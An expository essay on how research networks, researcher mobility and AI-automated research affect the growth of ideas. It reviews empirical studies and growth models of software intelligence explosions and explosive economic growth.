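BITNET, an early computer network that let academics exchange email and files, grew from three member institutions in 1981 to 225 by 1990. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, used the fact that universities joined at different times to study 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals. They compared pairs of universities that had both joined with pairs in which at least one had not, controlling for lasting differences between pairs.

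Collaboration between universities rose by 40 to 50% once both had joined the network. Middle-ranking universities gained most, largely by writing more papers with top-ranking universities nearby. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide the work, with a leading laboratory running the expensive equipment and people elsewhere analysing the data. The larger gains between neighbours suggest that email worked best for people who could also meet.

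Counting coauthored papers in a fixed set of journals shows who worked together but not whether engineers discovered more, because the total number of papers could hardly rise. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) comes closer to measuring discovery by counting patents. After a university joined BITNET, inventors connected to universities patented substantially more, mainly in new teams and in areas close to science, while corporate inventors without university connections did not. A general boom in patenting should have raised both groups' output, so the network is the more likely cause. However, universities chose when to join and may have done so when their research was already picking up.

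In the idea production function, joining such a network is a one-time rise in δ.

### Moving the researchers themselves

The largest estimates concern people who move. Among medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, those who move to the United States produce up to six times as much research as equally talented medallists who stay at home. Ganguli and MacGarvie (2025), in *Science Without Borders?*, a review of research on international science, take this figure from a 2023 study by Ruchir Agarwal, Ganguli and two colleagues. Comparing medallists partly corrects for the fact that migrants are often more able to begin with. But two teenagers with the same medal may differ in ambition, and the one who wants a research career has more reason to leave.

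Studies that deal with this problem more strictly find smaller effects. The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships pay researchers to work in another country and go to applicants who score above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it should be nearly identical. Stefano Baruffaldi and two colleagues found that winners near the cut-off moved more but did not publish more on average, although those who went outside Europe did. Another study with the same design found that fellows became up to five percentage points more likely to publish on new topics, so moving may change what researchers work on more than how much they publish.

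When foreign scientists leave the United States, the effect on their output depends on where they go. Fulbright scholarships require foreign students to return home after studying in America. Those who returned to rich countries were as productive as similar scientists who stayed, but those who went to a country in the middle of the world income ranking produced 44% fewer publications. They lost their American laboratories and colleagues, while their home countries gained some of what they had learned. Papers by Fulbright scientists from countries with little research were cited, on average, 152% more often in their home countries than papers by comparable scientists who weren't required to return.

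When researchers move, one country may also gain at another's expense. When the Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, doctoral students who had lost eminent supervisors did worse, while American patenting rose in the fields of chemistry where the exiles had worked. These effects can't be added together because nobody has a common measure of German dissertations and American patents. But if a mathematician produces six times as much in Boston as at home, the world probably gains, unless they merely take somebody else's post.

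### Why comparisons of whole countries are weaker

Economists have also tried to measure the benefits of foreign research from national productivity. In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman studied 22 countries between 1971 and 1990. They calculated each country's foreign research stock by adding up its trading partners' past research spending, weighted by each partner's share of its imports. If a country bought 60% of its imports from the United States and 40% from Germany, its foreign research stock was 0.6 times the American stock plus 0.4 times the German one. Productivity was higher where the foreign stock was higher, especially in countries that traded a lot.

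Wolfgang Keller (1998) then repeated the exercise with imaginary trading partners, chosen at random, and found spillovers at least as large. Coe and Alexander Hoffmaister replied that Keller's random weights were so similar that they amounted to a simple average of foreign research, and that the effect disappeared with weights that varied more. Their reply supports the claim that foreign research matters, but not the claim that its benefits spread through imports, since a simple average would do about as well as import weights.

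A more basic problem is that research spending and productivity both rose in nearly every country. Any two series that rise together will appear related, and the statistical methods of the early 1990s handled this badly. When Chihwa Kao and two colleagues applied a newer method to the same data in 1999, the effect of foreign research was no longer significant. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2009) found the effect again with data up to 2004. As with Jones's theory, a few decades of smooth national data cannot settle the argument. In the war and BITNET studies, by contrast, links changed at known dates and for some people more than others.

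### The United States and China

International collaboration grew for decades, and by 2020 it accounted for nearly a quarter of all published research (Martins and Schwaag Serger, 2023, in *An Age of Disentangled Research?*). China overtook the United States in the number of scientific papers in 2016, but after 2019 the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author began to fall. This share can fall even while the number of such papers rises, if research within China grows faster than research with foreigners.

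The number of joint papers by researchers in China and the United States fell. It peaked at 47,118 in 2020 by one count that Ganguli and MacGarvie cite, while Martins and Schwaag Serger see stagnation and decline from around 2018. Joint papers fell steeply in materials science but were still increasing in the arts and humanities. As of 2022, China's joint papers with European countries had not declined overall, and those with Japan, South Korea and leading research countries in Africa and Latin America were increasing.

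So far, Chinese researchers seem to be shifting to other foreign partners more than becoming isolated. From 2015 to 2022, the share of China's foreign collaborations that involved Americans fell by 15.4 percentage points. The share involving other Western countries rose by 10.2 points, and the share involving India and the Middle East rose by 5.2. Alternative partners can keep research going when one government restricts it. American research on human embryonic stem cells fell by 35 to 40% after the government limited funding in 2001, but recovered within a few years, partly because scientists worked with partners abroad.

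Changing partners can make researchers less productive, however. In 2018 the US Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. One study estimates that it reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States by 8 to 11%, with no similar fall among researchers in China. Another found that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues fell behind those who had worked with other foreigners. In interviews, scientists mentioned losing grants and students, and the time it took to change topics. Chinese researchers with American partners also fell behind those with European partners, and the most productive lost the most, as in the First World War.

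These losses are smaller than the one-third that Iaria and colleagues found, as expected, because Chinese and American scientists can still read each other's papers the day they appear. The losses also combine the effects of broken links, investigations and withdrawn funding. They add to the older evidence by showing that published papers do not fully replace working together.

### When more links remove variety

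Soviet isolation had the unintended benefit of leading Soviet and American mathematicians to develop different fields. Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow whose students opened fields that Americans had barely touched, while Americans developed others that the Soviet Union never took up. Diaconis could get help in 1990 because someone had spent decades working on different problems. If the two communities had been in constant contact since 1922, both might have followed whichever approach looked better at the time.

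Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) used a computer game to test how connections within a group affect innovation. Players combined ingredients to make better remedies. The game had more than one promising line of development, and the best remedies required products from different lines. In fully connected groups, players could see what everyone else had made, copied whoever was ahead, and soon all followed the same line. In partly connected groups of the same size, players saw the work of only some of the others at a time. These groups kept several lines going and eventually produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

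Suppose there are two lines of research, and the first looks better early on, so a group that shares everything has an 80% chance of settling on it. A single group ends up with only one line, so it can't combine the two. If the same people work in two separate groups, the chance that both lines survive is 32%. With five groups it is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. But each of the ten groups has only a tenth of the people, so it advances more slowly, and the groups must eventually make contact to combine their findings. Tasmania shows what may happen to a small group that stays isolated.

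David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, using simulated problem-solvers who copied more successful neighbours. On a complex problem, networks that spread information quickly did better at first and worse in the long run, because everybody settled on a good solution before anyone had found a better one.

Real people may not copy so readily. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a problem of the kind that should favour slow networks, but groups in fast networks did better. Whether dense contact does harm therefore depends on how the problem is built and on how readily people copy the current leader. Derex and Boyd's game is designed to reward variety. Scientific problems may often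 reward it too, but nobody has measured how often.

A field's size can also hinder new ideas, even if the links between researchers stay the same. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers also changed less, and new papers became less likely to ever join it. Chu and Evans argue that readers with too many papers to follow fall back on well-known work, so new ideas can't gain attention gradually.

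If they are right, doubling a field's researchers less than doubles its progress, which means λ is below one. But citations measure attention better than progress. Researchers might keep citing the same classic methods while using them to discover new things every year. Large fields also tend to be older, so they might produce fewer surprises because new ideas are harder to find (a higher β), rather than because journals are crowded.

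Iaria and colleagues found that the titles of papers from the two wartime camps became less alike. Derex and Boyd's groups benefited from this kind of variety, but the scientists who had been cut off still produced less, so none of this is an argument for isolation. The experiments do undermine the assumption that each additional link helps as much as the last. Dense contact may raise δ at first and lower it later, once researchers have used up the different approaches that separate groups had built up. Since science is still divided by field, language and institution, it is probably much less connected than the laboratory groups in which everyone was linked.

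### From research output to long-run growth

Most of these studies measure papers, patents, citations or the choice of topic, and follow them for a few decades at most. Even with perfect data on technology over such a period, we could not tell whether a lost link has a growth effect or a level effect. Suppose technology would grow by 1% a year without isolation, and isolation permanently cuts every researcher's discoveries by a third, as much as American biochemists lost relative to biologists. The table shows how far technology would fall behind if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0) and if they do (β = 3, with λ = 1).

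| Years after the cut | β = 0 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.9% lower | 4.2% lower |
| 50 | 15% lower | 10% lower |
| 100 | 28% lower | 12% lower |
| Long run | gap keeps growing | 13% lower |

After 15 years, about the time between the outbreak of war and the end of Iaria and colleagues' data, the two cases differ by less than a percentage point. The natural experiments are informative about δ, and so about how large the initial loss or gain might be, but they provide little evidence about β, which determines whether that loss or gain keeps growing.

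The size of the initial effect on the world as a whole is uncertain, because each study compares people who were more affected with people who were less affected. This comparison exaggerates the total loss if American biologists hired staff whom the biochemists could no longer use, but understates it if the biologists also suffered because some of their ideas used to come from biochemistry. Measuring the effect on world technology would require a second world with different links, and the closest substitute is still Kremer's comparison of a handful of regions cut off by the sea.

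## When AI research effort makes growth accelerate

If ideas get harder to find, enlarging or connecting the research workforce raises the growth rate of technology only temporarily. The growth rate can keep rising, though, if each improvement in technology also enlarges the research effort. In Kremer's Malthusian model, better farming fed more people, and more people found more ideas. This feedback ended after 1960, when people had fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that can do research could restore it, because their owners can run more of them by spending more money and improving the software.

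Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the past acceleration of growth by which inputs increased when output rose. Over the last 10,000 years, more output led to more labour, more capital and better technology. Falling birth rates ended the link between output and labour, which AI could restore.

The new workforce could be large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size for one company, OpenAI, whose computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that they had up to eight hours to complete. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, more than twice Jones's estimate for the whole world. Chan and colleagues allow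 for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

In this loop, a given stock of computers can run only so many AI researchers until software improves, just as a given area of land in Kremer's loop could feed only so many people until farming improved. Ord (2026) discusses both loops in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and expresses AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency.

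The analogy is looser in other respects. A human population takes decades to double, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for, although training alone can take three months or more for the next model. Malthusian populations also grew without anyone planning it. AI research grows only if companies pay for it and governments allow it, so a fall in profits or a new law could stop the loop whatever the values of λ and β.

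It isn't clear whether an additional person or an additional AI system adds more to research. Each additional person brought a different upbringing and experience, whereas copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, which would increase duplication and lower λ. But AI systems become more capable as well as more numerous, while inventors in 1500 were presumably born no smarter than those in AD 1.

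In most models of AI research, A is only the quality of AI software, whereas Kremer's A included every useful technique. Software could therefore improve very fast while progress in medicine or construction was still delayed by the need for experiments, materials and permits.

### The software loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The simplest economic version of the idea concerns software alone. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the number of computers is fixed. Let A measure how many AI researchers of a given ability those computers can run, so that research effort R is proportional to A. The growth equation then becomes:

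growth rate of A is proportional to A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Better software speeds up growth by adding researchers, but it also slows growth by leaving only harder improvements to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above one. If r is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below one, growth fades.

In Kremer's model, growth accelerates if r exceeds land's share of output. If that share is a third, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. With a fixed stock of computers, a 1% improvement in software lets the same computers run only 1% more AI researchers. This is equivalent to a land share of one, so r must exceed one for growth to accelerate.

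Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, with the total time since the start in brackets. The first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) | r = 1.4 (λ = 0.7, β = 0.5) | r = 1.4 (λ = 1.4, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 (12) | 12.0 (12) | 12.0 (12) |
| Second | 14.8 (27) | 10.4 (22) | 9.1 (21) |
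| Third | 18.2 (45) | 9.1 (32) | 6.9 (28) |
| Fourth | 22.4 (67) | 7.9 (39) | 5.2 (33) |
| Fifth | 27.6 (95) | 6.9 (46) | 4.0 (37) |
| Sixth | 33.9 (129) | 6.0 (52) | 3.0 (40) |

With r at 0.7, the sixth doubling takes almost three times as long as the first. Without the loop, with β at 1 and a fixed human workforce, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and the sixth alone would take 32 years.

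With r at 1.4, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 93 months in one case and 50 in the other. Growth accelerates in both cases because of the value of r, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β.

Software can't improve without limit, so r has to fall at some point. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by subtracting a fixed amount from r with each doubling until it reaches zero, when no further improvement is possible. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and software can double 33 times in all, an almost ten-billion-fold gain. This is well within the range they consider. Then r falls to one after nine or ten doublings, and growth begins to slow with more than two-thirds of the doublings still to come.

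Growth can also accelerate without becoming infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A instead of a power of A. Every doubling of A then raises the growth rate by the same amount, and the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so growth accelerates forever but A is finite at every date. Ord also shows that a fixed delay between one generation of AI and the next rules out infinite growth at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Economists use a power of A largely because it is convenient. It is therefore safer to claim that progress would accelerate than that it would reach a singularity, the date at which a model's output becomes infinite.

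### Estimates of r for AI software

Economists would ideally estimate r from a long record of research effort and software quality, but no such record exists for AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) instead used published papers to measure research effort in three areas of AI, and measured software quality by how far the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. They had only an average rate of improvement for each area, so they assumed that software had progressed at a constant pace. They then applied the statistical approach that Erdil and colleagues had used for the chess program Stockfish.

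Davidson and Houlden started from similar evidence and used their judgement to adjust it, partly to allow for AI systems becoming smarter. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared the efficiency of AI software with staff numbers at AI companies.

| Software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
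| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI software in general | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| AI efficiency | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. Ho and Whitfill's third area was reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Its range extends even lower, from 0.38 to 2.71. An earlier analysis by Daniel Eth and Davidson put r for software between 1 and 4.

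Ho and Whitfill distrust their figure for language models because counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others, such as a technique in modern language models that was inspired by work on computer vision. They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power is given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year over the same period, which puts r just below one. This method also leaves out ideas from outside, in this case what OpenAI learned from academics. Academic research effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

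A bigger difficulty is that these estimates come from years when the number of researchers and computing power grew together, whereas in the software loop only the number of researchers grows. If labour has a weight of one third in research, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to be divided by three. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below one. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already allows somewhat for fixed computing power. The size of the deduction depends on how heavily research relies on large experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

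The choice of units matters here, as it did with patents and productivity. The loop depends on how many more AI researchers the same computers can run, but most estimates of r measure how much less computing power it takes to train a model. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether returns are similar on the two measures. Some software advances also help only on large computers, so past growth in computing power may have produced part of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers. The true r would then be lower than estimated. Chan and colleagues add that it could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones can.

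They nevertheless calculate what Ho and Whitfill's figures would imply if r stayed where it is and nothing else got in the way. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the calculation runs as follows:

- λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
- Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.
- Growth is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
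- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, these doublings take about 17 months in all.

A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure is uncertain. It depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers find 2.6 times as many improvements, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above one unrealistic. As with the US economy, the data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either exponent alone. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but growth would take about 32 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

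### Efficiency and capability

Most of these calculations treat AI researchers as interchangeable units of effort. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computing students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord similarly argues that a model in which A represents efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

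Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given stock of computers does on those tasks. This division is slightly unusual because doing a task better counts as efficiency rather than capability.

Efficiency gains act like population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that the computers can support. New capabilities alone only spread the same computers over more tasks. They are still needed, because otherwise the additional AI researchers can only work on tasks AI can already do, and research is slowed by the tasks that still depend on humans.

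If a company has 100 human researchers and its computers supply only as much work as another 100, research effort can at most double, even if AI systems can do 90% of the tasks. If the computers are unlimited but AI systems can do only half of the tasks, effort can rise about sixfold at most, given Tadepalli's central assumption about how far extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is more than 360 times the original effort. Lasting acceleration requires both limits to keep rising fast enough, so each kind of progress has its own r, and both must exceed one.

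For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, as continuous rates, which gives 1.07. (A continuous rate of 0.86 means that the number of researchers multiplies by about 2.4 each year.)

Measuring capability is harder, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling puts roughly 60% of the remaining human-only work within reach of AI. Combining these figures with the growth in staff and the assumption about shortages gives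 an r of 3.45 for capability, well above one.

These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values for them from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Capability passed the test in 85% of the draws and efficiency in 56%, but both passed in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect what published studies happen to have found.

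The draws are more informative about which limit matters. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of them, so more favorable evidence on running costs would change the result more than faster growth in the time horizon. Learning the true speed of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than learning all the other inputs together. Tadepalli pools four estimates of that speed, which range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that help small systems as much as large ones.

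Tadepalli's results cover only AI labour. The model omits the computers researchers need for experiments and always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't be used to forecast what happens once AI does all the research.

### When output buys the researchers

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research group Forethought, describes two further loops that would give the software loop more computing power. In one, AI improves chip design, and in the other, it expands chip production. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the chip production loop about 80%. These are judgements rather than statistical estimates, but the general reasoning is sound, since a loop accelerates more easily when fewer of its inputs are fixed.

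The widest loop runs through the whole economy. Output buys computers, the computers do research, and better technology raises output. Write K for machines of every kind, including computers, and L for a fixed number of human workers:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is the percentage by which output, Y, rises when the number of machines rises by 1%, and 1 − α is the corresponding figure for human labour. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, machines grow roughly in step with output. Y is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), just as population was in Kremer's model. If machines also do the research, and society spends a constant share of output on it, research effort rises in proportion to output:

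growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates when r exceeds 1 − α. This is Kremer's condition again, with human labour in place of land.

An r below one can be enough to make growth accelerate because extra output leads to still more output, even before researchers find another idea. If α is 0.8, a 1% improvement in technology first raises output by 1%. Part of the extra output goes into machines, which raise output again, and so on until output is about 5% higher. Research spending also rises by about 5%, so research can produce the next 1% improvement in technology even if its returns are quite poor.

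| Loop | Fixed input | Share of the fixed input | Extra research effort from 1% better technology | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's economy | Land | 1/3 | 3% | above 0.33 |
| AI software | Computers | 1 | 1% | above 1 |
| Economy with α = 1/3 | Human labour | 2/3 | 1.5% | above 0.67 |
| Economy with α = 0.8 | Human labour | 0.2 | 5% | above 0.2 |
| Economy that needs no human labour | None | 0 | no limit | above 0 |

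Modern US estimates of r, at 0.25 to 0.33, are well below 0.67 but above 0.2. So even if the true r for the whole economy is no higher than these estimates, growth could accelerate once machines did most of the work in production and all of the work in research.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth can accelerate before machines do everything, provided that more machine work can make up for scarce human work. Where it can't, the human tasks limit the whole economy, and the paper emphasises full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

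The last row of the table is Erdil and Besiroglu's case, in which AI can broadly replace human labour. By the replication argument, doubling the number of machines and AI workers would then double output with the same ideas, and better ideas would raise it further. They examine nine objections and think most are unlikely to decide the matter. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

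In such an economy, even an ordinary improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate. Suppose machines produce output worth half their own value each year, and society reinvests 40% of it in more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines and output both grow by 20% a year. An improvement that makes every machine 10% more productive then raises growth to 22%. In today's economy, the same improvement would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and likewise conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would be enough to change growth dramatically. Land, minerals and energy would still be in limited supply, so the share of fixed inputs would be small but not zero.

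### Several kinds of research at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic feedback loops in one model. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth is explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

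A stripped-down version shows how the loops add up. Suppose that AI does the same share f of the tasks in every field of research and in production. The total capacity of AI is the quality of its software, times the quality of chips, times the amount spent on computers. Now let that capacity rise by 1%:

- Research effort rises by f% in every field, so software, chips and general technology each eventually improve by f% times their own r.
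- Output rises by f% directly and by a further f% times the r of general technology, and spending on computers rises with it.
- Capacity therefore rises again, by f% × (r of software + r of chips + r of general technology + 1).

Growth accelerates if this second rise is larger than the first. Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2 for software, and Jones puts it at 1/3 for the whole economy. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 gives an r of 5 when λ is 1. The bracket then adds up to about 7.5, so the threshold for f is 1/7.5, or about 13% of tasks.

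| Research that AI helps with | Sum in the bracket | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Software, chips and general technology | 7.5 | 13% |
| Chips and general technology | 6.3 | 16% |
| Software and general technology | 2.5 | 39% |

The threshold triples if chip research is left out, but hardly changes if software research is. Chips have given much larger returns to research than software has, and better chips also make every AI system cheaper to run. Most discussion of AI improving itself nevertheless concerns software, where copies cost little and results come quickly. The figure of 5 is based on past data, so the threshold would be higher if chips have become harder to improve.

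Davidson and colleagues also simulated a less even pattern of automation, fitted to trends in AI progress. AI does all of the research on software but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The arithmetic above helps explain why 5% can matter. Full automation of software research adds all of software's r to the total, and 5% automation elsewhere adds 5% of 6.3, or about 0.32. The total exceeds one if r for software is above 0.68. A software loop with an r of 0.7, which would fade by itself, could therefore accelerate with 5% automation in the rest of the economy.

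Thresholds as low as 13% depend on multiplying together the work done on different tasks, which assumes that enough AI work on some tasks can always make up for too little human work on others. Under that assumption, with 13% of tasks automated, a millionfold increase in AI capacity raises research effort about sixfold. If instead extra work on one task could not make up for a shortage of work on another, unlimited AI work on 13% of the tasks would only free people to concentrate on the other 87%, and research effort could rise by no more than 15%.

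Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over additional tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody yet has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold research back.

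## What limits the acceleration, and what has been measured so far

Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a day, and AI makes nine of them a hundred times faster. Those nine steps now take about two hours in total, but the tenth still takes a day, so the project finishes in 1.09 days instead of ten, about nine times as fast. Making the nine steps infinitely fast would only make the project ten times as fast as it was originally, while halving the time of the tenth step instead would make it about 17 times as fast.

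The tenth step is a bottleneck, which some economists call a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

Steps don't always limit each other so strictly. A chemist who is short of laboratory time can use simulations to pick more promising compounds. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If σ is zero, extra work can't make up for the shortage at all, as in the ten-step project. If σ is one or more, enough work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on the rest. The threshold of 13% of tasks in the simplified model of several research fields is based on the assumption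 that σ is one.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while all other work stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do perfectly | Share of costs | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
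| Software | 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.03 |
| All work done at a computer | 33% | × 1.19 | × 1.84 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | × 3.6 | × 89 |

The formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If all the office workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the second row with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 50% instead of 19%. The formula also leaves out any help that better software gives to research.

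### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. The trend in computer spending is one reason to think it is below one. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from around 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%, according to the January version of their paper. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

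One estimate of how far automation has gone comes from asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combined with official data on output and income, these figures imply that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If businesses had automated nothing more after 1950, at least 87% of their later productivity growth would not have happened. The tasks machines already did would have become extremely cheap, but growth would have been limited by the tasks people still did, because people improve slowly.

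Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If automation has gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their estimate that automation accounts for 87% of past growth has also changed between versions. It was above 100% in January, when they assumed a σ of 0.5. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts it at around half.

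They then simulate the future with λ at 1 and β at 3, which makes r a third. Research uses part of the economy's output, so automation speeds up research as well as production. In one scenario, automation continues as it has in business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed steady. In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

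Both scenarios use the same λ, β and σ, so the difference comes from how much new ideas improve machines. If the stock of ideas rises by 1%, people become p% better at their tasks and machines m% better at theirs. With k for the share of income that goes to capital, growth explodes if Φ is above one:

Φ = r × (p + m × k / (1 − k))

Jones and Tonetti set p at 0.5 and k at about 0.36. In the business scenario m is 4.13, which makes Φ about 0.95. In the computer scenario m is 9.96, which makes Φ about 2.06. The business scenario is so close to the threshold that a capital share of 38% instead of 36% would cross it. But crossing it would change little for decades, because growth near the threshold accelerates very slowly. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year if population grows 1% a year.

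Whether the last few tasks are ever automated also matters only later. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to roughly the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the business scenario, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures whether the economy was on this path or heading for explosive growth.

The computer scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. US business output grew by 2.6% in 2025, so the early part of that path hasn't happened, although it could still start later. The business scenario may be too slow, because it assumes that AI affects research only as much as earlier machines did. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti also tried a single 25% rise in research productivity, which put income in 2040 at 22% above its old trend instead of 4%.

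Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar complaint about timing. The blogger heard Jones present a later version, in which growth reaches 13% in 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then.

### Why the GATE model grows so much faster

The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE, in which spending on chips and algorithms lets AI do a growing share of the world's work. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world output in the model grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% once it can do 50 to 70%. They also ran a more cautious version, in which investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and workers can't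 move to other tasks. In that version, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

GATE's σ is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's, but this is probably not the main difference. Potlogea and Ho found that much tighter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration. The speed of automation matters more, as the formula above shows. Suppose machines take over tasks that make up 30% of costs and do them perfectly:

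| Time taken to automate 30% | Extra growth if σ = 0.3 | Extra growth if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% a year | 20% a year |
| 30 years | 0.5% a year | 1.8% a year |

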